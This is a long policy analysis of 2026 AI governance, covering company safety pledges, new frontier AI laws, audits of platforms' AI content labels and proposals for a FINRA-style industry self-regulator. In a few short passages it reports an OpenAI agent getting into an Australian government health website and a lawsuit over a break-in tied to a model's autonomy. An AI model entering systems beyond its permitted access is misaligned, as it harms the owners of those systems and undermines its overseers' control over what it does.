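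Faisal also reports that the task force will now communicate with the companies through the Frontier Model Forum. This would save officials from repeating the same conversation six times, but it would also give an industry body a role in a government programme and put it between the government and the companies the programme is supposed to restrain. Neither xAI nor Nvidia was a Forum member in September, so unless they have since joined, they would deal with the government through a body their competitors control. Officials could avoid both problems by using the Forum for technical discussions and asking each company directly whether it has met its deadlines.

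### The Dumfries House Principles

The day after the task force met, King Charles III launched ten principles for AI at Buckingham Palace. In September, he had invited technology executives to Dumfries House, his residence in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, then organised confidential discussions between them. Khaleej Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) reports that companies including Nvidia, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic helped to develop the text.

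IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026), which carries the launch announcement, describes the principles as a framework of human values and limits for judging choices about AI. They are not meant as regulation, and although the prime minister attended the launch, they are not strictly a pledge to a government.

Accounts differ on whether the companies signed the principles. LaCasse, citing the BBC, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft as signatories. Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to the principles but that none formally signed them, and that the text includes no enforcement or reporting provisions. By contrast, it was clear which companies had made the White House commitments.

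Several principles, such as the view that prudence at the frontier is common sense, are too general for a company to break. Others could have practical consequences. According to Freedom Bunker, one requires people to make any decision to kill or convict someone, or to deny a person care or liberty, and their part in it must be more than a formality. An insurer that let software reject claims for treatment, with an employee approving hundreds of rejections an hour, would clearly violate this. The AI company that sold the software might reply that the insurer made the decision, and the principles include no procedure for settling such a dispute.

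The document also calls for international agreement on "red lines", such as AI that helps to make biological weapons or copies itself without human control. A voluntary text can't create these limits, but it can make them harder for the companies to oppose later, because critics can quote the principles the companies supported. This could matter at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027, where the prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants leaders to ratify a global AI agreement.

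### From pledges to legal duties

California, Illinois and the European Union have made some safety duties binding on frontier developers, and Australia plans to. California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. The EU's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and companies can show that they meet them by following a voluntary code of practice.

| | White House Accord | California | EU | Australia's plan |
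|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety rules | Company sets minimum internal standards | Large developer must publish a framework and follow it | Under the code, company writes a framework and gives it to the AI Office | Company must maintain and publish a framework |
| Outside evaluation | By an auditor that the company hires | Not compulsory, but company must disclose how it uses outside evaluators | Normally expected under the code for the riskiest models | Company must allow it |
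| Reporting incidents | Not among the four layers | Deadline depends on severity | Under the code, deadline depends on severity | "Rapidly", with no period set yet |
| Penalty | None | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | "Significant", with no amount set yet |

The laws repeat much of what is in the pledges because lawmakers borrowed ideas that companies had already accepted. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington research institute CSIS, finds two common additions to the pledges. Most of the frameworks it examined protect whistleblowers, though the Seoul commitments and New York's RAISE Act do not. Many also require companies to report incidents, within 72 hours in New York. Voluntary pledges are weakest at revealing failures that a company would prefer to keep quiet, and both duties help the public learn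 about them.

California's law requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. A developer that ignores its own framework can be fined, whereas under the Seoul commitments it would face only criticism. The risk of a fine may even encourage companies to promise less. Each company still decides most of what its framework contains, and can change it if it publishes the new version and its reasons. Anthropic removed its pause pledge nearly two months after the law took effect.

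Australia's plan would go further. On 10 November 2026 the government announced six duties for frontier companies that operate there, with a new regulator to enforce them. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the duties include security controls at every stage of development and mandatory incident reports. The government has not published a draft law or a start date, and it still has to decide which companies count as frontier developers, for example by their computing power, their revenue or what their models can do.

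The government released a review's findings on the same day. An OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government health website that includes a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The government called the incident unacceptable and OpenAI's disclosure of it inadequate. This criticism is direct evidence against relying on companies to decide what to report, though it comes from a government whose own security had failed.

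A company required to report its failures may hide them if the reports could be used to punish it. The review recommended exploring "limited use" protections, which restrict how the authorities can use what a company tells them. The nuclear industry's inspectors keep their reports secret for a similar reason. A limited form of protection would let a company report a near miss without fear of punishment while still letting the regulator punish concealment. The government accepted the recommendation but did not mention such protections when it announced the six duties.

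### Has conduct changed under the law?

There is little evidence so far that developers behave more safely where the law requires it. Most of the largest had published frameworks before California made them compulsory, so the existence of a framework in 2026 is not evidence that the law worked. Because of the same selection effect discussed earlier, the law could get credit for what companies had already done voluntarily. It would be fairer to study developers that had no framework until the law required one, or to check whether companies now follow their frameworks more closely than before.

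The Hugging Face break-in happened six months after California's law took effect, so a duty to publish and follow a framework was not enough to prevent it. That doesn't show the law failed, since no safety law prevents every accident. The law may have more influence through the courts. Duball reports that the lawsuit over the break-in alleges a breach of California's computer fraud law, and that the plaintiffs cite the state's frontier AI law to argue that OpenAI can't use its models' autonomy as a defense. If a court agrees, companies will have a financial reason to contain their models, which no pledge has given them.

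Legal duties may already have affected what companies disclose. In its share prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and that its models' autonomy could increase the potential for harm. Companies that sell shares in the United States can be liable for misleading investors about serious risks. This gives them a reason to disclose risks in a prospectus, whereas they often have an incentive to reassure readers in a voluntary safety report. A prospectus is still an imperfect guide to danger, because lawyers list even unlikely risks to protect the company.

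Australia could provide better evidence if its plan becomes law. Researchers could compare how soon the same companies report incidents there and in countries that don't require reporting. They would have to interpret the number of reports carefully, because companies would have to disclose failures they can now keep private, so the number could rise even if the companies had become safer.

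## Content Credentials for AI-generated media

Google, OpenAI and other developers promised the Biden White House that they would build systems to tell users when content is AI-generated. The industry's main norm for this is Content Credentials, a technical standard for recording a file's origin and later edits. The public can't check many of the pledges companies make to governments, but anyone with a phone can test this one. Journalists have done so by making AI images and videos, uploading them to social media and counting the labels. In the largest test, in 2025, five platforms labelled about a third of the posts.

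### Who runs the standard

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) writes the standard. Provenance is a record of where something came from and what has happened to it since. According to C2PA's *News* page, Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic founded the coalition in February 2021. Google, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon joined its steering committee in 2024, and TikTok joined in July 2026. C2PA's member list now shows 11 steering members, which also include Sony and the advertising group Publicis. Arm and Intel have moved to lower levels of membership.

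C2PA calls itself an open standards organisation, but it is also an industry body, because companies that make or distribute media hold nearly all the steering seats, which are filled by invitation. The fee is $27,000 for steering members and $5,000 for general members, while contributors join free (C2PA, 2025). General members, such as the Associated Press and the human rights group WITNESS, can vote in the working groups that draft specifications, but only the steering committee can approve a specification for publication.

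Version 5.0.1 of C2PA's charter, based on a Joint Development Foundation template, requires a three-quarters vote when the committee can't reach consensus. If all 11 members vote, any three can block a proposal. Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok, which all own large platforms, could together block a change they disliked, although there is no public evidence that they have. The committee's chair, Clement Wolf, works on responsible AI strategy at Google, according to his ITIF profile.

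The charter also states that no member has to "announce or market" products based on the project. This sentence is in the section on competition law, so its main purpose may be to stop rivals from coordinating their products. It means a company can help write the standard without using it.

### How a Content Credential works

Suppose someone asks an image generator for a picture of a flooded city. If the generator supports the standard, it records in a manifest that AI made the picture, with which tool and when. The software calculates hashes of the picture and the manifest. A hash is a number that changes if anyone alters the data, even by one pixel. The software signs the hashes with the company's secret digital key and stores the manifest, hashes and signature in the image file.

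If the user crops the picture in Photoshop, the program can add a second manifest that describes the crop and includes a hash of the first manifest. Each further edit can add another. Anyone who opens the file with suitable software can then follow its history and detect tampering with an earlier entry.

When the user posts the picture, the platform can recalculate the hashes and check the signature. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) calls a credential "valid" if nobody has tampered with it or the picture, and "trusted" if the signer is also on C2PA's trust list. The platform can then read the field that declares whether the content came from a camera, AI or both, and show viewers a label. Some sites show a small "cr" badge that opens the full record.

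The signature identifies the signer and shows that the record is unchanged, but it doesn't prove that the record is true. C2PA's *FAQs* describe faking a credential as infeasible with today's technology. However, Katz (2026) points out in *AI Content Must Now Carry a Label* that a person can photograph a fake picture on a screen with a camera that signs credentials, and the camera will correctly certify that it took a photograph. Katz works for Encypher, which sells provenance technology, so he has no obvious reason to exaggerate the standard's weaknesses.

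### Where the chain breaks

The most common failure is simply that the manifest is lost. Uploading a file or converting it to another format often discards the manifest automatically, and a screenshot doesn't include it. Some generators never add a manifest, so people who want to deceive can choose one of those. Katz reports that Midjourney, a popular image generator, had set no date for adding manifests by August 2026.

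C2PA recommends combining the manifest with two backups. One is a watermark, an invisible signal in the picture, which can survive a screenshot but holds little data and can sometimes be removed or forged. The other is a fingerprint, a number calculated from the picture's content, which a service can use to find a stored copy of the manifest, although the matching is not exact. C2PA accepts that none of these techniques is enough alone.

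Viewers therefore can't infer much from a missing label unless platforms label nearly all AI content. If half of 1,000 posts are AI-generated and a platform labels a third of those, about 333 of the 833 unlabelled posts, or 40%, are AI-generated. If it labels nine-tenths, the share falls to 9%.

### What happened to uploaded files

In October 2025, journalists generated a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that it carried Content Credentials, and posted it on eight platforms with the default settings. The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) reports that all eight removed the credentials. Only YouTube gave viewers any notice, placing the words "Altered or synthetic content" in a description they had to click to see.

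One video can't show how often a platform labels AI content. But the journalists knew the record was in the file when they uploaded it, so the platforms were responsible for its loss. TikTok and LinkedIn had announced that they would use the credentials to label AI video. Meta and Pinterest had promised this only for images, so they had not broken a promise.

Indicator, an online publication that investigates digital deception, ran a larger test that autumn. Over three weeks it published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best on images, labelling 55%. TikTok labelled videos from its own AI tool but no others, and Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own generators. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute the findings.

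These results are much worse than the 92% that AI companies averaged on the labelling part of the White House commitments. That score relied largely on developers' own accounts, while the upload tests measured whether a label reached the viewer, which also depends on the platform.

Indicator repeated its test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, every platform except Instagram had improved.

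| Platform | Owner's position in C2PA at the time | Share of AI content labelled, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | Steering member (Microsoft) | 67% |
| Pinterest | Not on C2PA's member list | 67% |
| YouTube | Steering member (Google) | About 50% |
| TikTok | General member | About 33% |
| Instagram | Steering member (Meta) | 14% (15 of 105 images) |

LinkedIn and Pinterest tied for the best result among the five platforms. Steering members owned LinkedIn and also the worst platform, while Pinterest does not appear on the member list. Five platforms are too few to measure the effect of membership, but a seat on the committee did not guarantee that a company labelled AI content.

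Some of the failures began before the content was uploaded. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*, a summary by a standards body for the news industry, reports that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything made with OpenAI's tools. The content they missed must therefore have come from Google's or Meta's tools. Indicator found that Meta, which had been on the steering committee for 18 months, did not seem to add Content Credentials to files made on meta.ai, which would have left other platforms with no credential to read.

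### Why join without labelling?

A seat on the steering committee costs very little for a company of Meta's size. It gives the company influence over the standard and something to show regulators who ask what it is doing about deepfakes (realistic fakes of real people or events). The company gets these benefits as soon as it joins, even if users never see a label.

Labels may reduce the attention that platforms sell to advertisers. Billo's *Platform AI labeling in 2026*, a marketing company's blog post, gives a secondhand account of experiments at Copenhagen Business School in which emotional posts labelled as AI-generated drew about 46 points less emotional engagement than identical posts labelled as human-made. That figure may exaggerate a platform's loss, because platforms usually choose between an AI label and no label. Still, a platform that labels thoroughly could lose attention to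 one that doesn't, while both benefit if the public trusts online media more. The chemical industry had the same free-rider problem. A company that owns both a platform and an image generator has another reason to be reluctant, because labels may make its own product less attractive.

Technical difficulty is a more innocent explanation for the remaining gaps, but it is a poor excuse, particularly for Meta's failure to mark its own images. Platforms built their upload systems before Content Credentials existed, and preserving the record takes engineering work, yet three platforms could already recognise all of OpenAI's test content. Privacy is another innocent explanation, because provenance data can reveal where and when someone filmed a video, which could endanger a dissident. But a platform can show an AI label without publishing those details.

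Hany Farid, a specialist in detecting deepfakes, told Indicator that its first results suggested disclosure was "not the highest priority for platforms". Low priority fits the evidence better than a deliberate decision to avoid labels, since most platforms improved within five months. No published document shows that a company withheld labels to protect engagement.

### C2PA's reply

Andy Parsons of Adobe, a leading figure in C2PA, conceded after the first audit that "display on platforms is inconsistent". He said that many platforms read the data but sometimes used it only internally. He expected more of them to display it in the coming months, and the March audit partly confirmed this.

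C2PA addresses doubts about quality mainly through its conformance programme, launched in June 2025. The programme covers products that create or read credentials and the authorities that issue signing certificates. Products that pass go on a public list. By 14 May 2026, 54 products from 31 companies had passed and more than 120 other companies had expressed interest, according to C2PA's guidance. Companies can also declare that they meet the specification without going through the programme.

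The programme began with weak checks. Trust Over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025), notes from a presentation shortly before the launch, explains that participants would at first declare their own compliance, because audits were complicated and C2PA wanted to start quickly. C2PA now says each product is evaluated for conformance and security, and calls a pass an "independent signal". The signal is independent of the company that submits the product, but C2PA's steering members sell many of the products that need approval. Katz describes this as a system in which "private actors police themselves", and suggests that libraries, archives and museums could help decide which signers to trust.

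Even a strict conformance programme would not fix most of the failures the journalists found, because it tests whether a product writes or reads credentials correctly, not whether a social network preserves them and shows a label. A platform that deletes every credential can stay on C2PA's steering committee. C2PA could add a regular upload test and publish the results by platform, which would cost little and put pressure on members with poor scores.

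The coalition instead tends to publicise totals. In February, C2PA (2026) announced that more than 6,000 members and affiliates had live applications of Content Credentials. When TikTok joined the steering committee in July, C2PA (2026) praised the platform's "early and scaled implementation" and reported that TikTok had labelled over 3 billion items. That total includes labels based on watermarks and creators' own declarations, and C2PA did not say how many AI posts TikTok had missed. If TikTok labelled a third of its AI content, as in the March audit, about 6 billion AI posts would be unlabelled. The audit's files were not a random sample of TikTok posts, so the true number could be very different.

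Google also claims, in *Introducing Credentio* (Hanna, 2026), that nearly 40 of its products conform to the standard and have handled tens of billions of AI-generated files. This is good evidence that Google marks a lot of content, and Indicator independently found that its marking had become more consistent. Google's totals do not show how often people on YouTube or elsewhere see a label.

### What the law now requires

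The European Union and California have both made marking compulsory for AI developers. The EU's AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable form. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains that the duty began on 2 August 2026 for new systems and, after a grace period, on 2 December for those already on the market. Companies do not have to mark content that was in circulation before August, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

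People and organisations that use AI to make deepfakes must also disclose this, with some exceptions. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page by Slovenia's communications regulator, notes that the grace period never applied to this duty. Breaching either duty can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

California's AI Transparency Act has applied since 2 August to companies whose AI generators have more than a million monthly users. According to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026), these companies must put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, let users add a visible one, and offer the public a free detection tool. Government lawyers can seek $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation, so a year-long breach could cost about $1.8 million. Private citizens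 cannot sue under the act.

Early compliance with the detection duty looked poor. On 12 August, Indicator reported that it had found detectors for six of 13 companies and fooled all but one. The other seven companies may not have broken the law, since smaller generators are exempt.

The duties in force in December 2026 would not have stopped the platforms from deleting the Post's credentials. From 1 January 2027, California will require large platforms to detect provenance data, tell users what it shows and stop stripping it. Platforms must also let users inspect the data, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California AI Transparency Act including design requirements for large online platforms*. From 2028, new phones, cameras and voice recorders will have to create provenance records by default, although makers can let users turn this off. The EU's marking rule does not require platforms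 to preserve the data.

Neither law names C2PA. The EU's rule lets companies use other methods, which they may need for text because people can copy it without the file's metadata. California relies more on industry standards. *AB 853*, which added the platform duties, requires platforms to look for provenance data that complies with "widely adopted specifications", and Content Credentials are the leading candidate.

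This gives a voluntary norm legal force over companies that had neglected it, but also gives those companies some influence over their own legal duties. If the steering committee weakened the specification, platforms might have less information to detect and display. The standard's openness limits this danger. Anyone can read and use it without paying for a licence or joining C2PA, so outsiders could see a weaker version and object. But a new company still needs C2PA's approval if it wants other software to show its credentials as trusted, and in July 2026 the conformance programme had a queue.

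## Plans for a frontier AI self-regulator modelled on FINRA

No private body can fine a developer for breaking any of the voluntary AI norms described so far. In 2026 a Harvard law student, Google, the head of Google DeepMind and the US Treasury secretary all backed plans for a body with stronger powers, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers. By late September the government's version had stalled, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly preparing to launch a standards body without public oversight.

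### How FINRA works

FINRA is a non-profit corporation, but brokerage firms must join it before they can trade securities for customers because it is their only registration option (Thomas, 2026, *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*). It has more than 3,200 member firms. Industry fees fund its $1.3 billion budget, which is almost as large as that of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the public authority that supervises it.

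FINRA writes rules on matters such as customer protection, record-keeping and money laundering. Its staff examine firms and investigate suspected violations. It can fine firms, make them repay customers, suspend them or bar them permanently. A broker expelled from FINRA usually has to close, unlike a firm expelled from a voluntary body.

The SEC can overrule FINRA at each stage. Minor rule changes take effect on publication, but the SEC has 60 days to reverse them. Larger changes need SEC approval after public comment, which often takes a few months. The SEC can also rewrite FINRA's rules or take a firm to court itself. A firm that objects to a penalty can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

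FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry, according to *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026). The public governors cannot have a material business relationship with a member firm. If all ten industry governors voted together, they would still need two public governors for a majority.

Congress built this system over half a century. A 1934 law left stock exchanges largely to govern themselves. William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, wanted the government to keep a "shotgun, so to speak, behind the door", according to an essay from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Self-regulation left gaps, so in 1975 Congress gave the SEC more power to review and change the private bodies' rules. Brokers did not generally have to join a self-regulatory body until 1983, according to *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026), a Washington Examiner opinion article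 in favour of the AI plan. An AI body with voluntary members and no supervisor would be weaker than even the 1934 system.

### The Nasdaq pricing scandal

FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), owned the Nasdaq stock market and policed the dealers who traded on it. A dealer offers to buy a share at one price and sell it at a slightly higher one, and earns the difference, called the spread. In the early 1990s, Nasdaq dealers quoted most prices in eighths of a dollar (12.5 cents).

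Finance professors William Christie and Paul Schultz examined quotes from 1991 for 100 heavily traded Nasdaq stocks. In 70 of them, dealers almost never used odd eighths such as $20⅛. Avoiding odd eighths keeps the spread at 25 cents or more. An investor who bought 1,000 shares at $20.25 and immediately sold them at $20 would lose $250, compared with $125 if the spread were 12.5 cents.

Similar stocks on other exchanges traded at every eighth, so the type of company could not easily explain the pattern. Christie and Schultz asked whether the dealers were tacitly colluding, though they had no direct evidence of an agreement. Newspapers reported the study on 26 and 27 May 1994. On the 27th, dealers in Amgen, Cisco and Microsoft suddenly began to use odd eighths, and the average spread in those stocks fell by nearly half. An innocent explanation would have to account for so many competitors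 changing their habits on the same day.

The Justice Department brought an antitrust case, which 24 dealers settled in July 1996. An SEC report published the following month found that the NASD had known about the pricing convention for years without investigating it properly, and that dealers had too much influence over how the NASD enforced its rules. The NASD neither admitted nor denied the findings, but agreed to spend $100 million over five years on better surveillance and enforcement. Thomas adds that the scandal led the SEC to require seats for the public on the governing board.

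The NASD already had compulsory membership, legal penalties and a public supervisor, the SEC, yet dealers still overcharged investors for years. The SEC missed the overcharging, and two outsiders discovered it because they could obtain the dealers' quotes. Once the SEC knew about the problem, it had the power to force the NASD to reform. Outsiders have no comparable data on how AI companies test unreleased models, so they would find it much harder to catch an AI self-regulator that was protecting its members.

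The scandal also weakens one of Thomas's arguments. He expects members of an AI self-regulator to want strict enforcement, because each rule costs some companies more than others and those that can easily comply will want their rivals checked. Members may want this when a rule divides the industry. But Nasdaq dealers all profited from wide spreads, so none of them had much reason to complain. AI companies might similarly share an interest in a short testing period.

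### Misconduct by financial advisers

Economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru tested how well the system deals with individual offenders. Their 2019 study covered every financial adviser registered in the United States from 2005 to 2015. About 7% had a record of misconduct, such as a settled customer complaint or a penalty from a regulator. Advisers with a record were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct.

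Firms punished many advisers for misconduct. Of every 100 advisers with new misconduct, about 48 left their firm within a year, but about 21 of those 48 (44%) found another job in the industry within a year. About 73 of the 100 were therefore still working as advisers. The firms that hired those who had left tended to have worse records. Misconduct was most common in areas with many older or less educated customers.

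The study shows that publishing offenders' records was not enough to keep them out of the industry, because some employers were willing to hire them and some customers did not check the records. FINRA should not necessarily have barred all 73, since some settled complaints are minor and a firm may settle one that has no merit. The study can't show how advisers would behave without FINRA. Its data came from FINRA's own public register, which makes FINRA more open in that respect than the nuclear industry's inspectors, whose grades stay secret.

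Other critics think FINRA is too lenient with firms. In *A FINRA for AI?*, Kahn (2026) cites Brad Bennett, a former FINRA enforcement chief, who said some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply. Suppose proper supervision costs a firm $5 million a year. If FINRA fines the firm $8 million once every four years, the fines average $2 million a year, and the firm saves $3 million a year by not complying.

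Kahn also reports that FINRA can label a high-risk firm "restricted" to warn investors. FINRA didn't use the label in the first year, although SLCG Economic Consulting counted at least 13 firms that it thought deserved it. SLCG advises law firms on securities lawsuits, so it may gain from criticism of brokers, but it based the count on public records that others can check.

Fines would probably matter even less to an AI company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue. The threat to suspend a model would be more serious, as long as the regulator was willing to carry it out. But a suspension would disrupt every hospital, bank and software company that relied on the model, and their complaints could make the regulator hesitate. It would be easier to stop a dangerous model before release, because customers wouldn't be relying on it yet.

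### From Thomas's article to the White House draft

Mark Thomas, then a law student, published his first proposal in April 2026. Under it, Congress would require every frontier developer to join a self-regulatory organisation, and a new federal agency would have the final say over the organisation's rules and penalties. Thomas suggested using the Forum, which most of the companies had already joined, as the self-regulatory organisation. If a model scored above a set level on a test of biological risk, for example, its developer would have to submit further tests before release. If the developer released the model without submitting them, the Forum could suspend the model and fine the company. Thomas argued that binding rules would remove the competitive pressure that had led Anthropic to drop its pledge to pause.

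In June the government gave companies another reason to want a formal regulator. It imposed export controls that led Anthropic to temporarily disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and OpenAI significantly changed a new model at the government's request. Both companies called the demands excessive. The same month, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published a plan for federal AI rules. Thomas reports that Google's plan used the FINRA structure under the name "FARO".

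Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, followed with an essay on 14 July. He proposed a standards body that the leading AI companies would fund and the federal government would oversee. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. The body would decide which models counted as frontier models and test them for dangerous abilities. At first, companies would voluntarily submit their models for testing about 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, the government could make them compulsory for any frontier model sold in the United States.

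The idea won support from people who seldom agree about AI, including Elon Musk, Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella and David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump who generally opposes technology regulation. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, accepted the practical case for starting with companies that volunteered, but told Kahn's readers that he thought the plan lacked a precise timetable for making the system compulsory and independent audits of whether companies met the standards.

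Three days after the essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan for a regulator that would report to the SEC. According to Claims Journal's version of the story, Trump had not yet reviewed the plan, and it was unclear who would pay for the new body or what tests it would require.

The SEC knows how to supervise a private regulator, but it lacks the expertise and security clearances to judge whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. Thomas would therefore build the supervisor from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing centre in the Commerce Department. CAISI has the relevant skills but has been unstable. Its director resigned in July after about three months, and the administration had already replaced its first choice for the job because he had worked for Anthropic.

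Thomas's second article, published on 30 July, also revised his design to give the companies less control. In April he had proposed a board seat for each member, but now he wanted the members to jointly elect a few industry governors, with independent governors in the majority. Neither version reached Congress as an administration bill. According to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026), the White House drafted an executive order, but it failed to win enough support within the administration.

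### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on a standards body with other large AI companies, The Straits Times reports. The talks had begun before Anthropic's Dario Amodei publicly called for coordination on 12 September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. On 24 September, the same outlet's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the body was provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). The three companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight.

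OpenAI's statement is on the record, but the details of SAFA come from The Information's unnamed sources. Many of these details appear in 李's Chinese-language summary of the report, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. According to the summary, the White House draft stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it, and the White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government went any further. Meta and Nvidia signed the White House Accord a few days after The Information's report appeared, but the Accord created no regulator.

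SAFA would support outside testing of models before release, set rules for reporting safety and security incidents, and certify independent auditors. It would also work out how companies should keep the voluntary promises they have already made. This could be useful because vague wording made it hard for researchers to score the 2023 White House commitments.

The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. Some members thought that CAISI had too few resources to do all the testing, and wanted SAFA to supplement its work. Testing would require a large organisation. Thomas puts the pay of a good AI engineer at roughly $1 million a year, so 200 of them would cost $200 million a year, while the Forum's revenue in 2025 was $3 million. SAFA would also need expensive security, because foreign spies would want to get into a testing body with access to every company's unreleased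 models.

The group discussed well-known people for the leading posts, including former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden. Two candidates for scientific adviser were Beth Barnes, who founded the testing organisation METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Christiano has relevant expertise, but his board seat would give him a conflict of interest in judging OpenAI's models. Some of the people discussed had not yet been formally approached.

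There is no reliable evidence that SAFA had opened by early December. On 2 December, *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) still listed a self-regulator modelled on FINRA among the ideas that policymakers and commentators had "floated". SAFA is therefore best treated as a plan by three companies, one of which has publicly confirmed the general aim.

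The Accord's signatories are due to hire external auditors by 31 December, but SAFA is very unlikely to be able to certify any before then, even if it opens on schedule. The companies will have to choose their first auditors without its help, and SAFA might later find that the auditors its own founders chose are unsuitable.

| | FINRA | Hassabis's plan | SAFA, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for brokerage firms | Voluntary testing at first, later compulsory for frontier models sold in the US | Undecided, with three founding companies |
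| Funding | Industry fees | Leading AI companies | Not reported |
| Sanctions | Fines, repayment, suspension and expulsion | None at first, but an untested model could later lose access to the US market | Not set out |
| Public supervision | SEC approves rules and hears appeals | Federal government | None |

Thomas names three key features of a body like FINRA: compulsory membership, industry funding and a public supervisor that can veto its decisions. SAFA would lack the supervisor, and three companies can't make membership compulsory by themselves. Unless Congress acts, SAFA would have more in common with the Forum than with FINRA. It could still do more than the Forum has done if it published test results or refused to certify weak auditors. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, Steele (2026) concludes from the experience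 of finance that such bodies can play a narrow role but can't replace public oversight.

### Paying for an independent regulator

Industry funding is a greater threat to a regulator's independence when the industry has few companies. If FINRA's 3,200 firms all paid the same fee, each would supply about 0.03% of the budget. In a body with 12 equal members, each would supply about 8%, and in one with three members, a third. If membership were voluntary, the three-member body would risk losing a third of its income whenever it criticised a member, because that member could resign.

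Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, compare the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Companies that issued bonds paid the agencies that rated them, which gave the agencies a reason to rate them generously. FINRA's majority of public governors is meant to prevent this, but they warn that public governors can develop conflicts of interest over time. On FINRA's board, two governors changing loyalty could be enough to undermine this safeguard.

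The proposed remedy is to divide the work. Funders outside the industry would pay for writing the standards, companies would pay for shared testing equipment, and public-interest organisations would carry out the tests. Companies would also have to commit funding and access to their models for several years in a single agreement, so that they could not withdraw either after a bad result. The plan leaves open who the outside funders would be.

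Thomas would instead put a levy on companies that sell computing power, which would pass the cost on to all their customers. No AI developer could then threaten to stop paying. But Google, Microsoft and Amazon both sell computing power and build AI models, so some of the largest developers would still be among the main payers. A legal duty to pay would protect the regulator's independence more than the choice of who pays.

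Even an independent body would have trouble deciding what to certify. Nguyen and colleagues argue that current tests are too unreliable to support a lasting certificate for a model, and that the body should instead certify a company's procedures and continuous monitoring. This is reasonable for a product that changes every few months. But in the chemical industry, certificates for good procedures had no detectable effect on emissions or accidents. An AI regulator would need to check incidents and test results as well as procedures.

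### Entry barriers and open models

Sacks had seen merit in Hassabis's idea in July, but in late November he attacked a different plan, from Amodei, as regulatory capture. Amodei had asked Congress to consider compulsory audits, evaluators working inside AI companies and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a new model could help to develop the next one. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, reports Sacks's reply that these measures are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

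In April Thomas had answered this kind of objection by pointing out that a frontier model already costs billions of dollars in computing power. Safety costs of $20 million would add 1% to the cost of a $2 billion model but 40% to the cost of a $50 million model, so this answer holds only while frontier models stay expensive. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which Claims Journal describes as a rival to more expensive American systems. If cheaper developers can reach the frontier, compliance costs will matter more to competition.

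A threshold could address Sacks's concern about small custom models by exempting them. Thomas would start with models trained using at least 10²⁶ calculations, a level that only a handful of models on the market exceed, and later switch to a test of what a model can do. But Axios notes that smaller models can also be dangerous, especially if users can download them and remove the safeguards. A threshold based on ability would address both concerns better than one based on size or cost, but it depends on tests that are still unreliable.

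Whoever sets the threshold decides which companies have to pay and which have a say in the rules. Thomas would give this power to the public supervisor, because established companies have an interest in setting the threshold to suit themselves. Under the reported plan, SAFA would set it. 李 writes that SAFA is not expected to evaluate Meta and many developers of open models at first, but its standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry fear that open-model developers would then face rules they had no part in writing.

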